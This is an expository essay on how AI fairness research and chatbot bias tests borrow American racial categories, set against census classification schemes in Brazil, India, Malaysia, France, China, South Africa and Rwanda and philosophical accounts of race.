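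Academic work on fairness often draws explicitly on American law. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers on race from the field's leading conference between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 27 treated race as a legally protected class. One cited American law for a list of protected classes that included military history and family status, though few people outside the United States would think that veterans need protection from an algorithm.

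### Names, and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Users seldom state their race in a conversation, so researchers often use names as a substitute. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious applications, using names from Massachusetts birth records. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Later researchers could use larger tables. The Census Bureau publishes the racial breakdown of common surnames, and Evan Rosenman and colleagues compiled a table of names from the voter rolls of six southern states that ask voters for their race. These tables give the share of people with each name who chose each American racial category. They can't show whether a name is Yoruba or Igbo, or whether it belongs to a Brahmin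 or a Dalit, because the forms don't include those categories.

OpenAI used names from these sources in a very large test of ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the name changed the answer. The researchers took the first message of real conversations and generated replies as if the user had a name typical of one group or another. A second model, GPT-4o, then judged whether giving one reply to a member of group A and the other to a member of group B would express a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o was not shown which reply had been generated for which name.

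Chance alone produces some apparent stereotypes. Suppose a model recommends nursing or medicine at random, whatever the name. A quarter of the time it will recommend nursing to Mary and medicine to John, and a quarter of the time the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

H(A, B) = average over prompts of [P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair reverses it)]

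A model scores zero if names do not affect its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's summary of the study, reported harmful stereotypes in around 0.1 percent of cases overall and up to about 1 percent in some domains for older models. Answer quality did not differ significantly by group. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in travel, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

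The study compared each of three racial groups, Asian, Black and Hispanic, with White. Each of the four groups had 40 female and 40 male first names, taken from earlier research that drew on Rosenman's table among other sources. The lists apply American categories to names used around the world. More than half of the 80 Asian names are Vietnamese and only about ten are Indian, although India has more than ten times as many people as Vietnam. Malik and Rashad appear as Black names, though in Pakistan or Egypt they would not suggest that someone is Black. A Filipino called Jose would count as Hispanic, and Mickel found that some American studies class Filipinos as Asian and others as Hispanic. Because the study used only first names, it would also miss most of what Indian names convey about caste, which people usually infer from the surname.

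GPT-4o's judgments agreed least with those of human raters on the Hispanic category, one of the most American of those tested. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons and 0.67 for Black–White ones, but only 0.34 for Hispanic–White ones. Each figure rests on about 50 pairs of replies, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, a low measured rate of Hispanic stereotypes is weak evidence that such stereotypes are rare if GPT-4o and the raters often disagree about what counts as one.

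Eloundou and colleagues state most of these limits. All the prompts were in English, gender was binary, the name statistics came largely from the United States, and the study left out "age, veteran status, socioeconomic status, among others". They also tried a method that depends less on American records, in which the imaginary user gave a short profile instead of a name, such as "I'm a Hindu. I live in Canada." Bias was generally small for the three religions they tested, except when the model wrote stories. A researcher could write a similar profile for a Dalit user in India without a table of names.

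OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations, but a later published version is narrower. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, describes a test that compares male names with female ones on more than 600 deliberately difficult prompts, still with GPT-4o as the judge. It is the only test in the card's section on bias, and its description mentions no racial groups. The American racial categories were therefore dropped without being replaced by groups relevant to users in countries such as India.

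### Faces

Researchers need photographs labelled by race to check whether a system recognises some racial groups' faces less well than others'. Annotators usually assign these labels by looking at the pictures. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four such datasets, all of which used the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian or equivalents. They trace these categories partly to the US census, which has a single Asian group, and partly to what people can tell apart by eye.

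Khan and Fu tested whether racial categories had the same meaning in all four datasets. They trained one classifier on each dataset's racial labels, then ran all four classifiers on the same faces. Each classifier matched the labels for 81 to 93 percent of unseen faces from its own dataset, and for an average of 72 to 81 percent of faces from the other three. The categories thus overlapped across the datasets, but with considerable disagreement.

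They compared the categories using Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The average was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. To test whether too little training data had caused the disagreement, they split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having much less training data. This suggests that the datasets had conflicting rules for assigning race.

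High agreement between datasets can be a sign of stereotyped data. Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and found near-perfect agreement on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochis (0.35), a people of Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. Gambians scored 0.89. They conclude that the datasets agree about who is Black because they contain a narrow, stereotyped range of Black faces, which Gambians fit and Ethiopians don't. With only 27 to 49 photographs per group, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the finding that the classifiers disagreed systematically about particular people, across many pictures of each. A fairness test on such data could find that a system is as accurate on Black faces as on others without showing how well it works on Ethiopians.

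### Benchmarks and annotators

Text benchmarks took more from the civil-rights list. CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 set of paired sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are, covers nine kinds of bias, narrowed down from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's protected categories. BBQ, a 2022 set of questions that test whether a model guesses from stereotypes, also drew on the Commission's list. One item asks whether an Asian man or a Black man uses drugs. BBQ states explicitly that it was written for English-speaking American settings, but developers worldwide have since reported scores on it, usually without that qualification.

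Researchers in other countries have responded by writing their own benchmarks. A Korean version of BBQ added region of origin within the country, family structure, education and political orientation. IndiBias, an Indian benchmark from 2024, includes caste and region. These projects kept the American method but changed the categories, so a benchmark's format can evidently be used with groups other than the original ones.

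Annotators, who decide whether a sentence is hateful or an act acceptable, also bring in national assumptions, though less visibly. In *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries re-rated 300 everyday situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset of social judgments, and 300 sentences from Dynahate, a dataset of hate speech. The researchers averaged the ratings within each demographic group and correlated the averages with the original labels. For Social Chemistry, the correlation was 0.76 among people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for the "African Islamic" group of countries and 0.45 for Latin America. For Dynahate, it was 0.69 among White participants, 0.56 among Black participants and 0.43 among Latinos.

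Part of this gap is probably statistical. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings of the 300 situations, or about 28 for each, while Latin America supplied 281, or about one for each. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating and will correlate better with almost anything. Sample size can't explain the whole gap, because the Baltic countries reached 0.73 with only 140 ratings. Santy and colleagues also found that the datasets' labels tended to agree with the ratings of people similar to the original annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly white American women, but Dynahate's were mostly British, so the tilt is not purely American. GPT-4's own verdicts on hate speech correlated about equally with the ratings of White, Asian and Black participants (0.37 to 0.39).

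The study itself applied American categories abroad, grouping people in 87 countries as "Asian, Asian American", "Black, African American", "Latino / Latina, Hispanic", "Native American, Alaskan Native", "Pacific Islander, Native Australian" or "White". It isn't obvious where an Egyptian or a Kurd belongs. For the everyday situations, the results cover about 9,500 ratings from people who gave a native language, but only about 5,200 under these ethnic headings. One possible explanation is that some volunteers skipped the ethnicity question because no group fitted. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of opinions about chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, avoided this problem by letting participants describe their ethnicity in their own words.

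### Do the categories really come from the census?

AI researchers do not seem to have taken their racial categories directly from the American census, according to the best count of actual practice. Abdu and colleagues found "no evidence" that fairness researchers defer to common norms such as census categories. Of the 60 papers they reviewed, 24 named specific racial groups. Those 24 used 14 different schemes, none of which exactly matched that of the decennial census. Yet Mickel cites the same study for the statement that schemes with more than two races "tend to echo the US census".

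Both statements can be true, because researchers can use the official categories without following the official scheme. Abdu and colleagues looked for researchers who followed the scheme and found that they chose, merged and dropped groups as they liked, sometimes changing scheme within a paper. Mickel is describing the vocabulary they chose from. Eight of the papers had more than two groups, in nine different schemes. All nine included Black and White, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. The use of Hispanic suggests an American source, since few countries outside the United States would treat it as a main racial group. A researcher who started from British or Brazilian statistics would be unlikely to include it.

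Requiring an exact match with the census is also odd, because the census puts race and Hispanic origin in separate questions and adds "some other race", and hardly anyone building a fairness test would want all that. But the 1977 standard also allowed a combined question with Hispanic as one of five groups, and employers, schools and other institutions used that format for decades. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White is that list without American Indians, so it may derive more closely from administrative forms than from the census.

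Some papers took their groups from the data they used. One paper quoted by Abdu and colleagues kept race and ethnicity in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's office had recorded them that way. Adult, for years among the most popular datasets in fairness research, comes from a 1994 Census Bureau survey, and its racial values are the four races of the 1977 standard plus "Other". Researchers who used those values were therefore using the federal categories, whether or not they thought about the census.

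Computer science researchers then simplified the American categories. The most common scheme, used in 11 of the 24 papers in the sample, was just Black and white. Those two groups seemed essential because of American history, but there were also technical reasons for using only two. Some algorithms accepted only binary attributes, more groups took longer to compute, and small groups gave unreliable statistics. Another 12 papers left the groups abstract, so that any social category could take the place of race. Only three of the 24 papers described how they had classified people of mixed race, nearly two decades after the census began to accept more than one answer on race.

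Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their scheme. Alex Hanna and colleagues had similarly complained in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that researchers often adopt racial categories with little attention to the categories' histories or suitability. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, whom Mickel also cites on the resemblance to census categories, go further in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), arguing that American racial categories have been unstable and politically contested since the late nineteenth century and that there is "nothing fair" about them. This historical argument supports Mickel's point about origins, but it does not measure how many AI researchers use which groups.

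The count by Abdu and colleagues covers only one conference in its first three years, before most of the criticism of racial categories had appeared, and it excludes work inside companies. It is good evidence that early fairness researchers had no common standard, and that American law and the habits of computer science both shaped what they did. It can't show where today's behaviour specifications got their lists. Makers of name tables, face datasets and benchmarks often state their American sources, but the American origin of OpenAI's protected attributes is only an inference from the wording.

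## How other countries classify their populations

Most national censuses sort people by origin in some way, but few use the American categories. The sociologist Ann Morning compared census forms from the 2000 round (1995 to 2004) in a study that appears in *Social Statistics and Ethnic Diversity* (2015), edited by Simon, Piché and Gagnon. She started with a United Nations list of 231 countries and territories, 30 of which had planned no census. She obtained forms from 141 of the others and could read 138, in English or in translation.

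Morning looked for any question about membership of a group based on descent, including race, ethnicity, ancestry, tribe, indigenous status, and nationality where it meant origin. The definition excluded language, religion and legal citizenship because they are only indirect signs of ancestry. By this definition, 87 of the 138 censuses (63 percent) classified people by ethnicity. The table shows how many forms used each of the four most common terms. Some forms used more than one term. North America includes Central America and the Caribbean.

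| Region | Forms read | Counted by ethnicity | "Ethnicity" | "Nationality" | Indigenous group or tribe | "Race" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 18 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| South America | 11 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Africa | 18 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Europe | 36 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia | 36 | 23 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Oceania | 19 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 138 | 87 | 49 | 20 | 13 | 13 |

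Of the 13 places whose censuses used the word "race", 11 were former slave societies in the Americas or territories of the United States. OpenAI's hateful-content rule names race, which 13 of these censuses used, but omits the term that 49 used. The rule may still fit countries whose census never mentions race, since people there can still recognise a racist insult.

On most of the forms that used the word "nationality", chiefly in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, it meant ethnic origin. A Romanian citizen could answer Romanian, Hungarian, Roma, German or other. In France the word means citizenship, so a rule that protected "nationality" would mean different things to readers in Romania and France.

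Only the censuses of India and Nepal asked about caste. Morning gave every country equal weight, so India counts for no more in her totals than Nauru, which has about 12,000 people. She had every available form from Europe but fewer than half of the African ones, so the African figures are the least reliable.

### How the forms take answers

The 87 censuses used three formats. In 32, people had to choose from a fixed list, in 28 they could choose from a list or write in something else, and in 27 they simply wrote an answer. Fixed lists were the most common format in South America and Africa, lists with a write-in option in Europe, and blank spaces in Asia. The lists varied widely in length. Mongolia's form named one group, the Khalkh, and left a space for everyone else, while Laos offered 48 codes.

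Some forms presented ethnicity as a matter of opinion. Twelve, including Saint Lucia's, asked people what they considered themselves to be, and 18 others asked which group they belonged to. Most of the rest treated ethnicity as a fact to report. In Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia, the form said that answering was optional.

A few censuses asked different groups different questions. In Senegal, citizens gave their ethnicity and foreigners their nationality. Kenya had tribe codes for "Kenyan Africans" and asked everyone else for a country of origin. Few forms let people of mixed ancestry give more than one answer. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Ethnicity* (2003), a separate review of the same census round, found that only 11 of the 95 censuses that asked about ethnicity did so.

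Later counts give a similar picture. Morning (2016), in *Ethnic Classification in Global Perspective*, enlarged her sample to 162 forms, of which 99 (61 percent) counted people by ethnicity. The number using "race" rose from 13 to 19, largely because she had found more Caribbean forms. The best source on change over time is the early results in Kukutai and Thompson's *Ethnic classification in the national census, 1985‐2012*. The share of European countries asking about ethnicity rose from 58 percent in the 1990 census round to 83 percent in the 2010 round, by which time the share exceeded three-quarters in every region. These shares are not comparable with Morning's because they include questions about language. The researchers also had forms for only 70 to 85 percent of countries in each round, so part of the rise may come from which forms they found.

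### Whether an international classification is possible

The United Nations has declined to produce an international list of ethnic groups that the writers of AI rules could adopt. In its 1998 advice on censuses, it said that groups vary so widely between countries that "no internationally relevant criteria can be recommended", and its Statistics Division reached the same conclusion in a review five years later. Kukutai and Thompson also think that a standard classification would face serious challenges.

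Morning partly disagrees. She argues that race, tribe, nationality and similar terms all refer to communities of descent, much as different countries' definitions of "family" all refer to kinship, and that this common core makes international guidance possible. But she had searched the forms for terms that refer to descent, so it isn't surprising that the terms she found had it in common. Even if she is right, guidance on how to ask about ethnicity would be much easier to write than a list of the world's groups. The 2017 edition of the UN advice, for example, recommended that people declare their own ethnicity and be allowed to give more than one.

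The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the current edition of the United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025) in March 2025 for the censuses around 2030. The document recommends a set of core topics to every country, including age, sex, marital status and disability. It also covers ethnicity, religion, language and Indigenous peoples, but these are not core topics, so each government decides whether to ask about them.

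### Why states count

Scholars have mostly explained ethnic counting by its political purpose. Simon and colleagues distinguish six approaches. Colonial governments typically counted ethnic groups in order to dominate them. Some modern governments count to justify measures against discrimination, and others because they value cultural diversity. National minorities under threat may use the figures to demand more power. Governments that don't count may believe ethnic categories would divide the nation, as in France and much of West Africa after independence. Other governments that don't count may take pride in a mixed population and see no reason to divide it.

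A country can have several of these motives at once, or move from one to another while keeping the same categories. Classifying governments by motive therefore helps describe them but doesn't predict which will count people by ethnicity. Kukutai and Thompson (2015), in *‘Inside Out’*, looked for predictors in the census forms and population registers of 151 states from about 2000. If language questions are included, 71 percent of the states asked at least one question on ethnicity, but only 43 percent named any particular group on the form.

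The researchers used a regression to estimate how the odds of a country asking more ethnicity questions varied with each factor, holding the others constant. The odds were about 2.5 times as high in countries with a politically active group that had a strong claim on the state, such as an indigenous people or a regional nationalist movement (coefficient 0.91; e^0.91 ≈ 2.5). If a country without such a group had a 50 percent chance of asking more questions, a similar country with one would have a chance of about 71 percent.

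Pressure from abroad also seemed to matter. The odds that a state asked roughly doubled with each step on a scale of commitment to the international convention against racial discrimination, which took account of whether the state filed its reports on time and accepted complaints from individuals. Signing the convention alone made no clear difference. States with more ties to international non-governmental organisations were also more likely to ask. Richer states were less likely to ask, which surprised the researchers. States where most migrants were men, a rough indicator of temporary foreign labour, were also less likely to ask.

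States that became independent after 1965 had about ten times the odds of older ones, but this estimate is fragile, as it was only about 3.4 times before the researchers added the international factors. States earned one point on the commitment scale for signing the convention by 1975, which a state founded in 1991 could not have done. Adjusting for commitment may therefore have exaggerated the effect of recent independence.

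Neither an active minority nor commitment to the convention was clearly linked to whether the form named specific groups. So a minority may get a question about ethnicity onto the census without being named on it. All these figures come from a single period, and Kukutai and Thompson acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect.

### Colour in Brazil

Brazil's census records "colour or race" in five categories: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown), *amarela* (yellow, for people of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (indigenous). Brazilians generally choose among the colour categories by appearance, so full siblings can belong to different groups. The American one-drop rule, by contrast, classified people by ancestry alone.

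*Parda* began as something like a residual category. In 1940 enumerators drew a dash for anyone who was not white, black or yellow, and statisticians tabulated the dashes as *pardo*. In 2022 *parda* was the largest group, with 45 percent of the population. Many Brazilians would choose another word if they could. When a national survey in 1976 let people describe their colour freely, they used more than 130 terms, although a handful covered most answers. The census has never offered *moreno*, a very common answer that can mean a white person with dark hair or a person of African descent.

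In Brazil, who decides a person's colour depends on the purpose. In the census, people classify themselves. Since 2012, federal universities have reserved places partly by the census categories, with *preta* and *parda* combined. Some applicants have claimed a colour that others disputed, so many universities have set up panels to look at applicants and decide whether Brazilians would see them as black or brown. The panels judge appearance, not ancestry.

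### Caste in India

British officials counted all castes in India's censuses from 1881 to 1931. Independent India has counted only the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are legal lists of groups entitled to reserved seats and jobs. The lists differ by state, so a caste can be scheduled in one state but not in another. In the censuses up to 2011, the Scheduled Castes included only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Dalit family that had converted to Christianity therefore dropped out of the caste figures, even if its neighbours treated it the same as before.

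India's next census will include a caste question for everyone. The government published the questions on August 14, 2026, and Down To Earth's *Census 2027 to include question related to caste* (2026) gives the wording of the tenth as "Scheduled Caste (SC)/ Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". The main count starts in February 2027, according to The South First's *Caste appears in Census 2027 questionnaire* (2026). New Kerala reports that the count in snow-bound parts of the Himalayas was scheduled for September 2026. As of early December 2026, most Indians have yet to answer the question.

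Caste answers may be easier to record than to group. In 2011 the Indian government ran a separate caste survey that let people name any caste. It later told the Supreme Court that the survey had produced more than 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 castes in 1931. Many of the names were surnames, clans, subcastes or alternative spellings. *Registrar General notifies 40-question Census schedule*, an article on the Indian exam-preparation site Civilsdaily, reports that the 2027 census question will again be open, whereas recent state surveys used prepared lists. If so, officials will have to decide after the count how to group the names, and those decisions will affect the published figures as much as the question does.

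### Regrouping in Malaysia

Malaysia's colonial and independent governments grouped much the same peoples in different ways. *The Meaning and Measurement of Ethnicity in Malaysia* (Hirschman, 1987) traces the census categories from 1871 to 1980. The earliest forms listed many "nationalities", including Armenians, Jews and Bugis. From 1891 British officials arranged these under a few broad headings, with the small European population first. In the early twentieth century they began to call the groups "races".

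After Malaya became independent in 1957, its statisticians listed Malays first and eventually moved Europeans into "others". They also came to count people of Javanese or Sumatran descent as Malay, although colonial tables had often listed them separately. These changes produced the division into Malays, Chinese, Indians and others that Malaysians now know from official forms and party politics.

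Malaysia's ethnic categories have legal consequences, since the constitution provides for special treatment of Malays, and governments greatly expanded such preferences from 1971. The constitution defines a Malay as someone who professes Islam, habitually speaks Malay and follows Malay custom. The grandchild of a Javanese migrant can easily meet this test, while a Malay who left Islam would stop being Malay under this definition. The UN review identified language as the main criterion because the census asked for an "ethnic/dialect group". Language works well for distinguishing Hokkien from Cantonese speakers among the Chinese, but this criterion leaves out religion, which the legal definition of a Malay requires. A grader in Kuala Lumpur would find it difficult to say whether an insult to Malays concerned ethnicity or religion.

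### Legal limits in France

The French census does not collect data on race or ethnicity. A 1978 law prohibits the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions, including one for research under safeguards. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. It relied on the first article of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion.

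French statisticians mostly use citizenship and place of birth instead, and in 2025 they added an optional census question about where people's parents were born. They can use the answers to identify the children of Algerian immigrants, but not a Black Parisian whose parents were also born in Paris. They also can't distinguish Black from white families who came from Guadeloupe, because it is part of France.

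Researchers can detect discrimination without official ethnic categories. Kukutai and Thompson's argument that a state can't eliminate ethnic discrimination without ethnic data is too strong if it rules this out. In a French experiment published in 2010, Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort sent employers matched applications from two fictitious women with the same Senegalese surname, one with a Catholic first name and one with a Muslim one. The Catholic applicant heard back from 21 percent of employers and the Muslim applicant from 8 percent. The method resembles the name tests that researchers now run on language models. However, it can't show how many people in France face such treatment, or whether their wages are catching up.

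### A fixed list in China

The Chinese government officially recognises 56 *minzu*, including the Han majority, and has added none since 1979. The list grew out of the 1953 census, which let people name their own group and produced more than 400 names. The government then sent researchers to decide which names represented separate peoples. Thomas Mullaney (2011), in *Coming to Terms with the Nation*, describes how a team in Yunnan province reduced about 200 names to some two dozen within a few months in 1954. The team relied heavily on similarities between languages, using a scheme that a British army officer had devised half a century earlier.

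Some people in China still don't fit the official ethnic categories. The Mosuo, who live around a lake on the border of Yunnan and Sichuan, are classified as Naxi in Yunnan and mostly as Mongol in Sichuan. Several hundred thousand other people belong to groups that the state has never classified. If a company chose the groups for its discrimination tests from the official list, the tests would not mention the Mosuo.

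Morning classed China's census question as open because people write the name of their group in a blank space. But she warned that such questions may offer little choice where identity documents already determine the answer. A Chinese identity card states the holder's *minzu*, and children take the *minzu* of one parent.

### Official groups as instruments of harm

A scheme that fits local history can still be cruel. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 classified every resident as white, coloured or native, and officials used the 1951 census to begin the register. The act defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, but excluded anyone who looked white and was generally accepted as coloured. Boards heard disputed cases, and inspectors sometimes put a pencil in a person's hair to see whether it would fall out.

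A person's classification under South Africa's Population Registration Act determined where they could live, whom they could marry, which schools they could attend and whether they could vote. It could also divide families. In 1966 officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a ten-year-old with two white parents, as coloured, and she could no longer attend her white school. Parliament repealed the act in 1991. The census still uses similar groups, partly to measure the damage apartheid did, but it asks people to classify themselves.

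In the early 1930s, Belgian administrators in Rwanda began issuing identity cards that marked each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. The three names were much older, but the boundaries between the groups had been looser, and some families had moved from one to another as they gained or lost wealth and standing. The cards made membership hereditary, with children assigned to their father's group, and the government kept the cards after independence in 1962. During the genocide of 1994, in which at least half a million people died in about a hundred days, militias at roadblocks demanded the cards and killed people identified as Tutsi. The cards made it much harder for Tutsi to escape to places where nobody knew them, though they did not cause the genocide, and many killers already knew their victims as neighbours. The new government removed ethnicity from identity cards.

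In both countries, officials attached a group to a named person in a record that others could consult. Neither a published census table nor a rule against insulting Tutsi does this, but an AI system that inferred a user's ethnicity and stored it would come closer to doing so. These cases also weaken the idea that a company could avoid a parochial scheme by adopting each government's own categories, since in 1980 that would have meant using apartheid categories for South Africa.

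### When counting changes the answers

The wording of a census form can affect the answers people give. In 1996 the Canadian form listed "Canadian" for the first time among its examples of ethnic origin. According to the UN review, the number of people giving that answer rose from 763,000 to 5,193,000 in five years. Most of them had probably given an answer such as English or French before and preferred the new example, rather than having changed their view of themselves.

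Rewards can have a similar effect. China's Manchu population more than doubled between the 1982 and 1990 censuses, from 4.3 million to 9.8 million, which births alone could not explain. In the 1980s the government had made it easier for people to correct their registered *minzu*, and minorities received advantages in university admission and family planning. Some people were probably reclaiming an ancestry that their families had hidden for safety, while others may have wanted the advantages.

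These totals show that answers changed, but not whether people came to see themselves differently. *Endogenous Race in Brazil* (Francis and Tannuri-Pianto, 2013) comes closer to testing this. It examined applicants and students at the University of Brasília, which began to reserve places for black students in 2004. The quotas led some people to misrepresent their race but led others, especially those with the darkest skin, to consider themselves black. Official categories can therefore change identities as well as answers, at least where something valuable depends on them. It is much less clear that a category on a form has this effect when it brings no benefit or penalty.

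### How the schemes differ

The table compares the five national schemes with those of apartheid South Africa and colonial and post-colonial Rwanda. The criterion for assigning people to groups is often the least visible feature of a scheme, because a question about "race" or "ethnic group" on a form seldom specifies whether the answer should depend on ancestors, looks, language or the person's own opinion.

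| | Attribute asked | Who decides | Answers allowed | Number of groups | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, census | colour or race | the person; for quotas, often a panel as well | one | 5 | appearance, as people describe it |
| India, 2027 census | caste or tribe | the person names it; the state decides which are scheduled | one | thousands | descent |
| Malaysia, census | ethnic or dialect group | the person, from a list of codes | one | 4 broad groups with many subdivisions | descent and language; for Malays, also religion and custom |
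| France, census | none; citizenship and birthplace instead | not applicable | not applicable | none | not applicable |
| China, census and identity card | *minzu* | the state sets the list; parents register the child | one | 56 | descent for each person; largely language for the list |
| South Africa, 1950–1991 | race | officials and boards | one | 3, later subdivided | appearance and social acceptance; later also descent |
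| Rwanda, 1930s–1994 | ethnic group | officials | one | 3 | the father's group |

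## Whether racial and ethnic categories keep their meaning across borders

Countries sort people by different criteria, so the same word, even correctly translated, can cover different people in different places. A rule against demeaning Black people may protect rather different sets of people in Atlanta and in Salvador, Brazil. Philosophers disagree about whether anything important about such a category stays the same from one country to another. Some think that races exist only where people use racial categories, while others think that the pattern behind them is widespread. At least one thinks that the American races match divisions in human genetics.

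### Race as a local practice

Root (2000) argues for the local view in *How We Divide the World*, writing that "Race does not travel." Some men who are black in New Orleans today would once have been octoroons there, and would be white in Brazil. Socrates would be white in Minnesota, but he had no race in ancient Athens because the Athenians did not divide people by race. On Root's account, someone belongs to a race in a given place only if people there use that race to divide one another, whether or not that person accepts the label.

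Root argues that race is real even though people invented it. He compares it to theft, which did not exist until people invented property but which anyone could then count. On his account, a social category is real when people enforce rules about how its members ought to live. Zip codes, which Americans also invented, do not meet this test, because nobody thinks that people in one zip code ought to live differently from people in the next. By the same test, race was most real in the American South when the law kept black and white people apart.

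Official lists can help make a category real. Root says that if only government statisticians divided Americans into black and white, those races would be illusions, but that laws and policies using the list give people reasons to conform to it. By the same reasoning, a company that puts "Hispanic" in its rules does not create a Hispanic group in Madrid, where the word would cover nearly everyone.

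It is less clear which place's categories apply when a conversation crosses borders. If a Brazilian in Boston asks a chatbot for a joke about a cousin in Salvador and posts it for American readers, the cousin may be white in Salvador but black to those readers. Root also distinguishes being black from being taken for black, but a mistaken belief often matters more for a rule about conduct. For example, a landlord who turns away a Sicilian because he thinks the man is Algerian has still discriminated.

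In *How Race Travels*, Ludwig objects that the local view leaves out what countries share. European settlement and the Atlantic slave trade shaped both Brazil and the United States, which helps explain why both rank people by colour, even though they draw the lines in different places. He proposes comparing countries by what people there associate with a group and by what is true of its members. For instance, South Asians in Canada are more likely than other residents to be Muslim and to be well educated, but in Saudi Arabia they are less likely to be either. The label "South Asian" is usable in both countries, but a bias test written for Canada would cover the wrong stereotypes for Saudi Arabia.

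### A definition that travels

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, offers a single definition under which each country can have its own races. A group is racialised in a given context if its members meet three conditions:

1. People observe or imagine bodily features in them and take these as signs of ancestry in a particular part of the world.
2. The prevailing ideas of the place mark people with those features as suited to a higher or lower position.
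3. This marking helps to keep them in that position.

Under Haslanger's definition, a group can be a race in one country or period and not in another. Americans once treated the Irish, Italians and Germans as races, for example, but no longer do. Haslanger suggests keeping "ethnic group" for people with a shared origin whom nobody ranks as a race. Brazilians and Americans disagree about who is Black, but her definition can describe how people classify others by race in both countries.

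She chose the definition for a purpose and does not present it as the only acceptable one. She mainly asks which concept of race would be most useful in fighting injustice, rather than what people mean by "race" or what the word actually picks out when they use it. More recently, Haslanger (2020), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, treats social kinds as things we discover through inquiry, much as entomologists can find out what a silverfish is. On that approach, facts about Brazil or India could show that a definition needs changing.

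Caste mostly falls outside this definition of race. Dalits inherit a low position, and other people's ideas about them help to keep them there, but Indians seldom identify a Dalit by bodily features that suggest ancestry in another region, as the first condition requires. The Burakumin of Japan, who descend from outcast communities and look like other Japanese, don't meet that condition either. A rule that protected "race" in this sense would therefore still need a separate entry for caste or descent.

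Ludwig, by contrast, worries that the definition settles some cases too easily. It seems to count Tibetans and Uighurs as races in China, whereas a definition that ties race to white supremacy would not. He thinks both answers oversimplify. Rule writers can often leave open whether such groups are races by listing ethnicity as well as race in a rule against abuse.

A rule that protects people by *Rasse*, the German word for race, could cover the right people and still trouble many German readers because of the word itself. According to Ludwig, Germans associate the word so strongly with Nazi doctrine that calling races real sounds like a mistake, even if the speaker means only that society treats people differently. In 2010 the German Institute for Human Rights published a paper that argued for removing the word from the constitution's ban on discrimination to strengthen the fight against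 racism. The governing parties dropped a plan to do so in 2024, after the Central Council of Jews had argued for keeping the word.

### Official races and genetic populations

Spencer (2014) argues in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* that the official American races are not merely social. He says that when Americans use "race" as the census does, the word refers to a set of five populations that geneticists found by other means.

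The geneticists take DNA from people around the world and have a computer program sort them into K clusters, so that people within a cluster are as similar as possible. The researcher chooses K. When K is 5, the clusters are roughly sub-Saharan Africans, East Asians, Native Americans, Oceanians, and a "Caucasian" cluster of Europeans, North Africans and people from western and southern Asia. Spencer measured how well these match the five races of the 1997 federal standard:

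J(A, B) = (ethnic groups in both A and B) ÷ (ethnic groups in A, B or both)

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the federal categories and the genetic division, Black, American Indian and Pacific Islander each scored 1, Asian scored 0.69 and White scored 0.57. Asian and White scored lower because the federal standard counts South Asians as Asian, while the genetic division groups them with Europeans.

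The five population clusters are not very different from one another. About 93.2 percent of human genetic variation lies among individuals within local populations, 2.5 percent among local populations in the same cluster, and 4.3 percent among the five clusters. The evidence comes from DNA that does not code for proteins, and Spencer says that it implies no difference in intellect or morals.

In *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem*, Spencer (2019) cites three studies in which Americans' main genetic ancestry predicted their answers to the official race question with 93.7 to 99.8 percent accuracy. The two highest figures leave out Hispanic participants, many of whom find no official race that fits them. The results are still strong, but Spencer notes that the same method would not work in Brazil, where people judge race mainly by colour.

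Even if the match is real, it offers little help against discrimination, because people often discriminate within a cluster. Hutu and Tutsi both belong to the African cluster, Brahmins and Dalits largely to the one that includes Europeans, and Malays and Malaysian Chinese to the East Asian one. The five clusters could therefore be useless to someone writing a rule for Rwanda, India or Malaysia.

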